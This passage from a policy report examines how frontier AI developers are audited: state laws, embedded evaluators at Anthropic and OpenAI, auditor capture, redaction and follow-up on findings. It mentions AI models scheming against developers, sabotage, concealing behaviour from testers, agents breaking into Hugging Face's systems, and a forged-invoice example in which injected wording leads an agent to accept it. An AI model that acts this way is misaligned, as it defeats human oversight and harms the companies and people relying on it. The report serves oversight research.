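|---|---|---|
| Illinois | SB 315 | Requires frontier developers to commission an independent third-party audit every year, with rules on access, record-keeping and publication |
| California | SB 813 | Tells a state agency to gather working groups that will write standards for auditors |
| California | AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone outside it from offering or conducting an AI audit |
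| Virginia | HB 797 | Orders a study of how the state could license AI auditors, which may lead to a bill in early 2027 |

Illinois has created demand for audits while California and Virginia are still working on the supply of auditors, so an Illinois developer may have to hire one before any state has decided what makes an auditor competent.

California's ban on unregistered auditors could keep out the least serious firms. It could also cause trouble for outside investigators, depending on how officials interpret "conducting an AI audit". The ProPublica journalists who exposed the flaws in the criminal risk score, for example, were not registered auditors.

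As of December 2026, no U.S. federal law requires independent audits of AI models. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require them for the largest AI companies' language models. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports parts of the bill, the first time it has backed a federal mandate of this kind. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, also has a part on independent verification and whistleblower protection.

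A legal duty to be audited makes it harder for a company to send the auditor away. But New York's experience suggests that a duty achieves much less if the company still picks the auditor and nobody checks the auditor's work.

### Embedded evaluators

While lawmakers debated, some companies began letting evaluators work in their offices. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company do this and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same.

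Anthropic's arrangement began in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic requires evaluators to own no shares in the company. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

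OpenAI followed on November 16 with a pilot involving four organisations, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its protocols cover a secure environment on site, discussions with employees, the disclosure of conflicts of interest and "cool off periods". (In auditing, a cooling-off period is usually a gap before someone may move between the auditor and the auditee.)

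Two of the four have described their tasks in some detail:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will look for attempts by models to undermine their own alignment or control, or that of their successors. They will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could spot it in the models' reasoning.
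- Transluce, a non-profit lab, will be on site for six weeks. Its task is to review the tests that OpenAI itself runs for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour after training, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

This is narrower than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the four choices and notes that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but concludes that the pilot does not keep Altman's promise. An assessor with six weeks and a fixed topic usually can't follow a worrying lead into another department the way an employee can.

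Mowshowitz finds it plausible that OpenAI's pilot satisfies the White House accord, as the company claims. If so, a company can meet the accord's requirement for an external auditor with a few short assessments on agreed topics.

### Capture or ignorance

Capture means that inspectors gradually adopt the outlook of the people they inspect. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks working in the auditee's office makes this more likely. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes his account of auditors who get their badges, go to staff drinks on Friday nights and make friends whom they find hard to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

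Some METR staff were friends with AI company employees before working alongside them. Gyges points out that METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. One of the lead outside investigators of an OpenAI security incident is married to a man who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, though METR says he joined after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluate frontier models. They are probably right, but this means that the people best able to judge a lab's work will often know the people who did it.

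The argument for embedding auditors in the company is that outsiders see too little. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that evaluators have often received only the finished model, shortly before its release, when it may be too late. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Apollo Research argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Companies also use their models internally long before they sell them. Much of the risk depends on conditions inside the company, such as whether its monitoring covers every use and how staff respond to an alarm, and an outsider who can only send questions to the finished model can't observe these.

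Apollo Research was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the argument, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But Chiodo agrees with much of it. He told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is as helpless as one with none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily". Interviewing an AI company's engineers properly requires spending time with them.

Both sides therefore want auditors to talk to staff. They disagree about whether an auditor can do so and remain critical, and there is little evidence so far. An encouraging sign came in November, about three weeks after Anthropic announced the embedding, when METR published a review which found that the company's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up its research. But three weeks is too short for an auditor to lose its independence, so METR's reports after a year or two will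 be a better test.

Amodei compared embedding evaluators in an AI company to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its employees. Gyges objects that a bank supervisor works for the government and the bank can't make them leave. The company's power to remove evaluators seems a more serious problem than their socialising with its staff. A regulator can reduce capture by rotating inspectors between companies, as some financial audit rules require, but rotation helps little if the company can cancel the arrangement after a bad report. A law giving embedded evaluators a right to stay would keep them inside the company and remove its strongest means of pressure on them.

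### An experiment with independent appointment

The best evidence on who should appoint and pay auditors comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant normally chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 plants, which they selected at random. The experiment ran for two years and changed four things for these plants:

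- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers returned to the plants and repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The remaining plants kept the old system. The engineers took readings there too, so the researchers could compare what auditors reported with what the plants emitted.

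Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine dust from the chimneys), while the engineers' readings showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful only under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from more honest auditors. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

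The plants got random assignment, central payment and repeat readings together, so the results do not show how much each change contributed. A government that copied only the random assignment might see less improvement, because an auditor who knows that nobody will repeat the measurements can still save effort by inventing them.

The scheme should carry over well to simple systems such as hiring software, because an impact ratio, like a dust reading, is a number that a second person can check. New York could keep a list of auditors, assign one to each employer, pay them from a fund to which all employers contribute, and have a second firm recalculate some of the results from the raw data. Eleven firms had already published audits under the law by late 2024, so the city would have several to choose from. A repeat check would probably have caught the audit that used randomly generated scores.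 But Gujarat's regulator could punish plants that broke a legal limit, which gave them a reason to clean up. New York's law has no pass mark, so honest audits there might change the published figures more than the hiring.

Frontier AI is a harder case. Random assignment works when auditors are roughly interchangeable, but few organisations can assess whether a model is scheming. Companies would also resist giving auditors they don't know access to their most valuable systems. AI audits also have no equivalent of the dust reading, with its agreed instrument and legal limit.

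Central payment is the easiest part to copy. The six companies that signed the White House accord could pay into a common fund, which an independent body would use to pay auditors. For repeat checks, a second team could rerun a random sample of the first team's tests. Both changes would reduce an auditor's incentive to overlook problems, though neither would help the auditor decide what to measure.

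### Auditors that share the auditee's model

An auditor can also depend on the auditee's technology. Many auditors now use AI models to read logs and grade answers, and the model they use may be the one under audit or a closely related one. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay invoices, and wording in a forged invoice leads the agent to accept it. If the auditor's checking tool runs on the same model, the same wording may well lead the tool to accept the invoice too.

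Ghanem and Al-Bander express this with a standard formula from probability. Let *a* be the chance that the agent misses a fault and *b* the chance that the auditor misses it. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Then:

chance that both miss = *ab* + *ρ* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

If the agent and the auditor each miss 10% of faults and their misses are unrelated, the second term is zero and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so 1% of faults escape both. If the correlation is 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, so 5.5% escape. If the correlation is 1, the auditor misses exactly the faults the agent misses, and 10% escape.

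You can't see this in the auditor's own accuracy, because the auditor catches 90% of all faults in each case. The difference appears only among the faults that the agent missed, which are the ones that matter. Out of 100 such faults, an auditor whose misses are uncorrelated with the agent's catches 90, while one with a correlation of 0.5 catches 45.

Adding more auditors of the same kind does not solve the problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a model from reliability engineering in which some faults get past every system that shares a component, while each system misses other faults by chance. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, about 5.3% of faults would get past every such system. A company running a hundred checkers on the same model would still miss at least that share, whereas one checker with unrelated blind spots would reduce the share missed to 1%.

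The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured it for real audits. Related evidence suggests it can be high. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families together provided only about as much information as two independent judges. Choosing a model from a different vendor therefore helps less than one would hope. People make correlated mistakes too. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed together far more often than chance would predict, probably because some inputs were hard for everyone.

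An auditor who uses AI can reduce the risk by choosing a model from a different family than the auditee's and having a person repeat the checks that the conclusion depends on. The audit report should name the models the auditor used, so that readers can see whether the auditee's own model was used in the audit.

### Too few qualified people

Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match each role on the development team, because auditors can't audit a role they don't understand. By that standard, hardly any organisation could audit a whole frontier company. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, while Anthropic employs thousands. Both Anthropic and OpenAI chose METR as an embedded evaluator within about a month, and some of its staff must also do METR's other research.

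Experts are scarce, and AI companies want to hire the same people. METR's $71 million suggests that money is a smaller constraint, at least for the best-known evaluator. Governments face the shortage of experts too. Raji and colleagues note that a 2022 US bill proposed 75 new posts at the Federal Trade Commission to make up for the agency's lack of capacity.

Larger firms could fill part of the gap. The defence contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations focus on performance and leave out important questions, such as how often a model writes insecure code or how much its answers vary. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. The labs have the expertise, but a competitor would have a reason to exaggerate faults, and few companies would show a rival their best work.

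Accounting and security firms know how to test whether a company follows its own procedures, while AI researchers know how models behave and how people attack them. Desai argues that an audit needs both kinds of expertise and that neither alone is enough to assess every part of an AI system. This probably means joint teams in which each member signs off only on the part they examined.

### Accreditation

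Most buyers cannot judge an auditor's competence themselves. In other fields they rely on accreditation, in which a recognised body checks the auditor. For AI the main standard is ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025. It sets rules on impartiality and staff competence, among other requirements, for organisations that audit and certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. Those certificates cover a company's procedures, so accreditation does not show that an auditor can find a hidden flaw in a model.

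Some newer schemes add technical tests. Desai describes a joint scheme from AICPA, the American accountants' association, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls over security and similar matters, with tests that assessors run on the agents every quarter. The scheme is too new to have much of a track record.

Stricter entry rules would also have drawbacks. If California's register admits only firms that already resemble accounting firms, it could exclude small research groups with the most relevant skills. An expensive process could make audits unaffordable for smaller developers, as Desai also warns. Regulators could also end up licensing people to apply tests that don't work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations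 that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

Until licences are better evidence that an auditor is qualified, anyone who hires one will have to do some of the checking themselves. It makes sense to ask for the names and experience of the people who will do the work, a list of everything the firm has earned from the auditee in recent years, and an example of an audit that reached an unfavourable conclusion. A firm that has never failed a client may have audited only clients that deserved to pass, but it should be able to explain what would make it fail one.

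## Agreeing the terms: scope, standard, publication and duty to respond

A competent, independent auditor can still produce a useless report if the terms are bad. Before work starts, the auditor and the company need to agree in writing what the auditor will examine, against which standard, and how much confidence the conclusion should give. They also need to agree who may publish the results, what the company may remove from them, and who must act on them. If they leave any of this vague, the company usually decides it later, when it already knows what the auditor found.

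Consider again the hospital that hired a firm to check whether its program for flagging high-risk patients misses more women than men:

| Term | Vague wording | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "The risk program" | The firm tests last spring's version, but the hospital has since installed another |
| Standard | "Fair to women" | The two sides argue over how large a gap is acceptable after they have seen the gap |
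| Assurance | "A thorough review" | Readers assume the firm checked the patient records, but it took them as given |
| Publication | "Results will be shared" | The hospital shares them only with its own board |
| Redaction | "Excluding confidential information" | The hospital decides that the size of the gap is confidential |
| Response | "The hospital will consider the findings" | Nobody has to fix the program or explain why not |

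Terms can also be too restrictive. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope when they find something unexpected, and to define their own measures instead of confirming the ones the company preselected. Outside investigators of an OpenAI security incident worked from seven questions. An agreed list like this keeps an inquiry focused, but the agreement should include a way to add questions.

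### Scope: the model, the product or the company

An audit of a model covers how the model behaves under test. An audit of a product also covers the instructions, filters and tools the company built around the model. An audit of the company adds its security, its safety decisions and the models it uses only internally. A conclusion at one level is weak evidence about the others. For example, a chatbot may refuse every dangerous request while the company stores the model's weights where a thief could copy them.

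The scope must also specify which model versions the conclusion covers. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. It added that the argument would hold for future models within certain limits. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed. But METR relied partly on redacted information when it judged that Opus 4.1 fell within those limits, so readers had to trust its judgment about which models the conclusion covered. A clause about future models is useful when companies release new ones every few weeks, but it works better if outsiders can apply the limits themselves.

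METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* took a company-wide approach. The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers), and described how they used and monitored AI internally. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of tying it to product launches, so it can also cover models that a company never sells. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved what non-public information could appear in the public report.

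OpenAI's embedded assessments have narrower scopes. METR's first one covers a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Mowshowitz, METR sets its own priorities within that run. This is a reasonable compromise, because OpenAI decides where METR may look but not what it looks for. Transluce will assess how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. Even if it finds them excellent, a reader could not conclude that OpenAI's models pass them.

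### The standard: a claim, a threshold or a legal duty

The easiest standard to agree on is the company's own claim, because the company has already written it down. But the company chooses how much to claim. Even so, an auditor can find that the evidence doesn't support the claim. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February report said about the risks of automating AI research, and decided that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and earlier research on how badly people answer such surveys.

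A claim can be true even if the argument for it is weak, so the terms should call for separate verdicts on the claim and the argument. In its sabotage review, METR separately graded whether Anthropic had supplied enough information, whether Anthropic's reasoning was sound and whether METR agreed with the claim. METR agreed that the risk was low but listed three significant problems with the argument.

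A published threshold looks more objective, since the company has committed to it in advance. Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI speeding up AI research. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR could read, was less certain and gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

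METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

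A numerical threshold in a policy therefore settles little by itself. The terms also need to specify how to measure the quantity, whether forecasts count, and what happens when the estimate is just below the threshold but its uncertainty range extends well above it. If the threshold is meant as an early warning, it would be sensible to treat it as crossed unless the company can show otherwise, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed warning.

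#### Vague duties in the Digital Services Act

The advantage of a legal duty is that the company didn't write it, but legislators often use broad wording. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, shows how auditors handle such wording. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The audits cover, among other things, the algorithms that recommend posts and the systems for removing illegal content.

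Some of the duties are easy to check. Platforms must keep each advertisement in a public archive for a year after it last appeared, so an auditor can look for a sample of old ones. Other duties are much harder to audit. Platforms must assess "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or to children, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. Lam and colleagues would not accept that standard as a criterion, because an auditor cannot establish by observation whether a measure is proportionate.

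The European Commission's rules for these audits require "reasonable" assurance, the higher of the two levels used in financial auditing, but they don't define the law's broad terms. Each platform tells its auditor which benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor has to judge whether they are good enough. In the first reports, which the platforms published in late 2024, auditors often used the platform's own definitions of unclear terms. For example, if the law requires "timely" answers to complaints and a platform defines this as within 30 days, an auditor who accepts that definition would pass the platform for answering on day 29. The audit would then be testing something close to a company claim instead of a legal duty.

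For each duty, the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative makes the overall opinion negative. The first auditors passed the platforms on most duties and failed them on some. The overall opinion doesn't show whether a platform failed one minor duty or twenty duties, so the separate conclusions are more informative.

Auditors may also decline to reach a conclusion if they explain why. Several did so in the first round for duties that the Commission was already investigating at the same platform. An audit firm would understandably avoid contradicting a regulator, but readers got no opinion on some of the questions they cared about most. Contracts for AI audits could require the auditor to report the evidence even when it offers no verdict.

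Regulators could also publish benchmarks for the broadest duties. That would make audits of different companies comparable, though companies might then do only what the benchmark requires. A workable compromise is for the auditor to publish which benchmark it used, who proposed it, and whether the company would have passed a stricter one.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can examine the same company against the same standard and still deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that every audit of a frontier AI company state its AI Assurance Level, or AAL. The levels differ in how much of the company the auditor examines and how much it takes on trust:

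| Level | Status in January 2026 | What a reader could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best existing practice | The system that the auditor tested had the reported properties, if the company's information was accurate |
| AAL-2 | A near-term goal | The same, plus a broader view of risks across the company, with less reliance on its statements |
| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | The conclusion covers the relevant systems and processes, and few assumptions remain unchecked |
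| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | The company did not deceive the auditor about anything that would change the conclusion |

They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. At both levels, a company that lied skilfully could still get a favourable report. This is a good reason to print the level next to the conclusion, because most readers will assume an auditor would have noticed the deception.

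The levels describe how thoroughly an auditor has looked, not how safe a company is. A company could pass an AAL-1 audit and then fail an AAL-2 audit without changing anything, because the second auditor looked in more places. An audit can also be much more thorough in some areas than in others, which a single level doesn't show. METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 involved the deep access to internal data that AAL-2 calls for, but it focused on one question, so it provides no comparable assurance about, for example, the company's protection against theft.

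### Who may publish, and what the company may remove

In November 2025, an outside tester of OpenAI's unreleased models could need the company's permission to publish anything. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with testers. One requires testers to submit research for "review and approval in writing" before publication, and treats the outputs of unreleased models, and any work based on them, as confidential. Another makes the terms of the agreement confidential, although OpenAI chose to publish these excerpts.

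OpenAI said it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and pointed to work that METR, Apollo Research and Irregular had published after such a review. These reports show that OpenAI does give permission to publish, but readers can't tell from them what a tester left out because it expected a refusal.

A year later, both OpenAI and Anthropic offered their embedded evaluators better terms:

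| | OpenAI's contract excerpts, 2025 | OpenAI's embedded pilot, 2026 | Anthropic and METR, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the conclusions | The tester, but OpenAI must approve publication | The assessor | METR, with no veto for Anthropic |
| What the company may remove | Anything it counts as confidential | It may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information | Any non-public information |
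| What the assessor may say about removals | Only what OpenAI approves, if the terms are confidential | Whether they affected the conclusions | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether findings depended on it |

The right to describe the removals is a major improvement over the older terms, under which readers might not have known that anything was missing. Apollo Research calls this right "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. Readers who know that a conclusion depends on hidden evidence can at least give it less weight.

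Apollo Research's terms also bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to the summary Mowshowitz quotes. This rule is hard to enforce, because facts that embarrass an AI company are often commercially sensitive too. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. It is independent of management but belongs to the same organisation.

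Another restriction in the OpenAI pilot could matter more than redaction. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, the kind outsiders know least about, but it is allowed to publish results only for released models. If it finds a serious fault in the internal model alone, the board committee will learn of it but the public won't.

Apollo Research also may not publish what it learns in interviews with OpenAI's employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. This keeps one employee's mistake from becoming a public finding. But it lets OpenAI keep the most revealing conversations out of the report by declining to confirm them, even though access to staff was the main argument for embedding evaluators. Apollo Research is allowed to say when this happens and how it limits the conclusions.

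Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, because publishing one early helps attackers. It makes less sense for a finding that a company's safety argument is weak, because attackers can't exploit that. In either case, the terms need a date after which the auditor may publish even if the company hasn't finished its fixes.

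### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

As an example of these terms in practice, METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

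METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

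When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the difference might be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps about 80%.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Readers can still see much of the benchmark analysis. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

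*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic would be unable to silence its evaluators. Anthropic did prove unable to suppress their conclusions, including an unwelcome one about the August risk report, but it was much more able to keep their evidence from being published.

#### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' answer

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It had explained in October that some information relevant to safety, such as details of computing power and training, could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would therefore see the information and publish their evidence and reasoning. Brundage and colleagues also accept that many details should stay confidential, and that outsiders would need an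 expert to interpret them anyway.

The argument is stronger here than in most audits. If AI is dangerously speeding up AI research, then publishing how Anthropic achieved this would help its competitors do the same and could make the danger worse. For the same reason, a company will often have the best excuse to hide the most important evidence on this subject.

Cotra answers that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment. Evaluators in a young science will make mistakes, and other researchers need to see the evidence to find them. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to interpret it. A second group of experts would be especially useful when the first group disagrees about what the evidence means.

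Brinsa complains that the public got the verdict without the evidence. Mowshowitz writes that former OpenAI safety researchers consider the company's terms unacceptable.

A company can have good reasons to keep parts of an audit report confidential, but it should not be the only judge of what stays hidden. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform may remove confidential information from the public version of its audit, but it must send regulators the complete report and its reasons for each removal. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to boards and, in some cases, regulators. A developer worried about helping competitors could also let a second evaluator read the whole file and publish whether it reaches the same conclusion as the first. This would reveal almost nothing to competitors, and the public would no longer depend on one team's judgment.

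METR's earlier work provides a test for individual redactions. When Anthropic asked it to comment on the redactions in the 2025 sabotage report, METR considered how much the company had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether they outweighed the public's interest, and whether the missing text affected any disagreement between METR and Anthropic. METR found the redactions small and justified. On one point it recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had removed, which the company did in the final version.

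A check on redactions misses evidence that the company never put in its report. Anthropic's February 2026 report contained no specific redactions for METR to review, but it relied substantially on internal evaluations, monitoring and a staff survey that readers saw only in summary. METR did not review whether leaving this material out was appropriate. The terms should therefore extend the check to all the evidence the conclusion depends on.

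### Who must act on the findings

Many audit agreements cover publication in detail but barely address what the company must do after the audit. The Digital Services Act sets out this duty unusually clearly. A platform whose audit is not fully positive has one month to state in writing how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations. If it rejects a recommendation, it must justify the decision and say what it will do instead. It must publish this response along with the audit.

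Frontier AI developers rarely have such a duty. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public signs that they respond anyway. Stephen Casper, who also led the earlier paper on black-box access, and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed down the findings:

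- The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.
- Of these, 211 were unfavourable findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, judged by the developers' own safety frameworks.
- Of 179 findings that met criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented.

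The researchers found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding government action.

Companies may act on outside findings without saying so. The researchers counted a response only if the company publicly described a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly linked it to the outside finding. A company that fixed a fault quietly, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not responding. Companies can have innocent reasons for silence. Describing a new safeguard can help attackers get around it, and a developer that retrains a model may fix many problems at once without tracking who reported each.

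Companies also respond to some findings before publication. An earlier draft of METR's sabotage review listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems, and the final version listed 9 and 3. Anthropic had addressed some of the issues in the meantime, which readers know only because METR mentioned it in a footnote. These were changes to a report, but a company could fix a model during an audit just as quietly.

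The study therefore shows only that companies publicly documented a response to 25 of the 179 serious findings, or 14%. It can't show that they ignored the other 86%, and the true share with a response could be anywhere from 14% to 100%. Even the documented responses may not have fixed the problems. The study counts findings, so a weakness that several teams reported may appear more than once.

The figures do show that outsiders usually can't tell whether an evaluation made any difference, which is a problem even if the companies fixed everything. A customer who reads that a model helped testers plan a cyberattack needs to know whether the model would still do so. The objection is also weaker than it seems, because companies can document their responses when they choose to. When outside experts reviewed OpenAI's tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss, the company recorded which recommendations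 it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

An audit contract can require the same. It should name the person who must respond, set a deadline, and require a written answer to each finding. For serious faults, it should also let the auditor retest after the repair, because the company's claim to have fixed the fault needs checking too. If publishing the details would help attackers, the company can describe the repair to the auditor privately, and the auditor can confirm publicly that it works.

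### How weak terms lead to audit-washing

Audit-washing can happen even when the auditor is honest. Suppose a company sells a chatbot for teenagers and hires a firm to test whether the chatbot leaks personal data. The firm tests it competently, finds no leaks and writes an accurate report. The company then advertises the chatbot as "independently audited for safety". Parents will assume that somebody checked how it responds to a child who talks about self-harm, but the firm was never asked to test that.

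If the terms are vague, the company can choose a standard it already meets, leave out how little the auditor verified, or publish a summary that omits the unfavourable findings. It can also count work that isn't an audit. OpenAI lists Goodfire among its embedded assessors, although Goodfire's findings will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Such work can be valuable, and Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns, but helping a company debug its training is different from telling the public whether the company's claims are true.

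A narrow audit is not audit-washing if everyone describes it accurately. When Transluce announced its pilot, it said its access was "not comparable" to an employee's and promised to report which requests for further access OpenAI declined. Saying this publicly makes it harder to present six weeks of work on one set of tests as an examination of the whole company.

An auditor can protect its reputation with two contract clauses. The first lets the company cite the audit only alongside a short, auditor-approved statement of the scope, standard and level of assurance. The second lets the auditor publicly correct misleading claims without permission. A company may have innocent reasons for refusing the second clause, but the auditor should find out why before signing.

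## Getting the information: access, data, computing power and people

Even good terms don't put any evidence on the auditor's desk. What the auditor needs depends on the question, and so does the company's reason for refusing it:

| Question | What the auditor needs | Why the company may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Does the hiring tool select fewer women than men? | Many real decisions, with each applicant's sex | Applicants' privacy, and the risk of a discrimination claim |
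| Can a user get instructions for making a weapon out of the chatbot? | The chatbot as sold, and the model without its filters | Security, since a successful attack could leak |
| Does the model conceal something from its testers? | Its activations, weights and training data | Trade secrets, and the risk that someone steals the weights |
| Did managers know about a fault before release? | Internal test results, incident records and staff | Legal liability |

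Developers have good reason not to send a model's weights to an auditor, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any safeguards. Even black-box access carries some risk. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite research in which people with ordinary query access worked out features of a model, extracted its training data or used its answers to train an imitation. But paying customers already have that access, so giving it to an auditor adds little risk.

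Legal risk is the least persuasive reason to limit auditors' access, because the developers who face the most of it are the ones who most need an audit. Casper and colleagues point out that deeper access could expose weak performance or careless risk management, which could damage a developer's reputation and possibly make it liable. They also note that Google, when lobbying the European Union in 2021, claimed without evidence that there would "always be better methods" for checking an AI system than access to its source code.

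Companies can also hand over a large amount of material that doesn't answer the question. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, in *Auditing AI*, compare what an auditor can learn from four parts of a system:

- Training data can show whether the company cleaned its data and balanced it between groups. It can't show whether a hiring tool discriminates, because a developer can build both a fair and an unfair tool from the same data.
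- A description of the training procedure can help to explain a fault in the finished system. It also reveals the most trade secrets of the four.
- The untrained model is a kind of blueprint. When Twitter published the code of its recommendation system, for example, readers learned that half of a user's posts came from accounts the user didn't follow. But many different systems can come from one blueprint.
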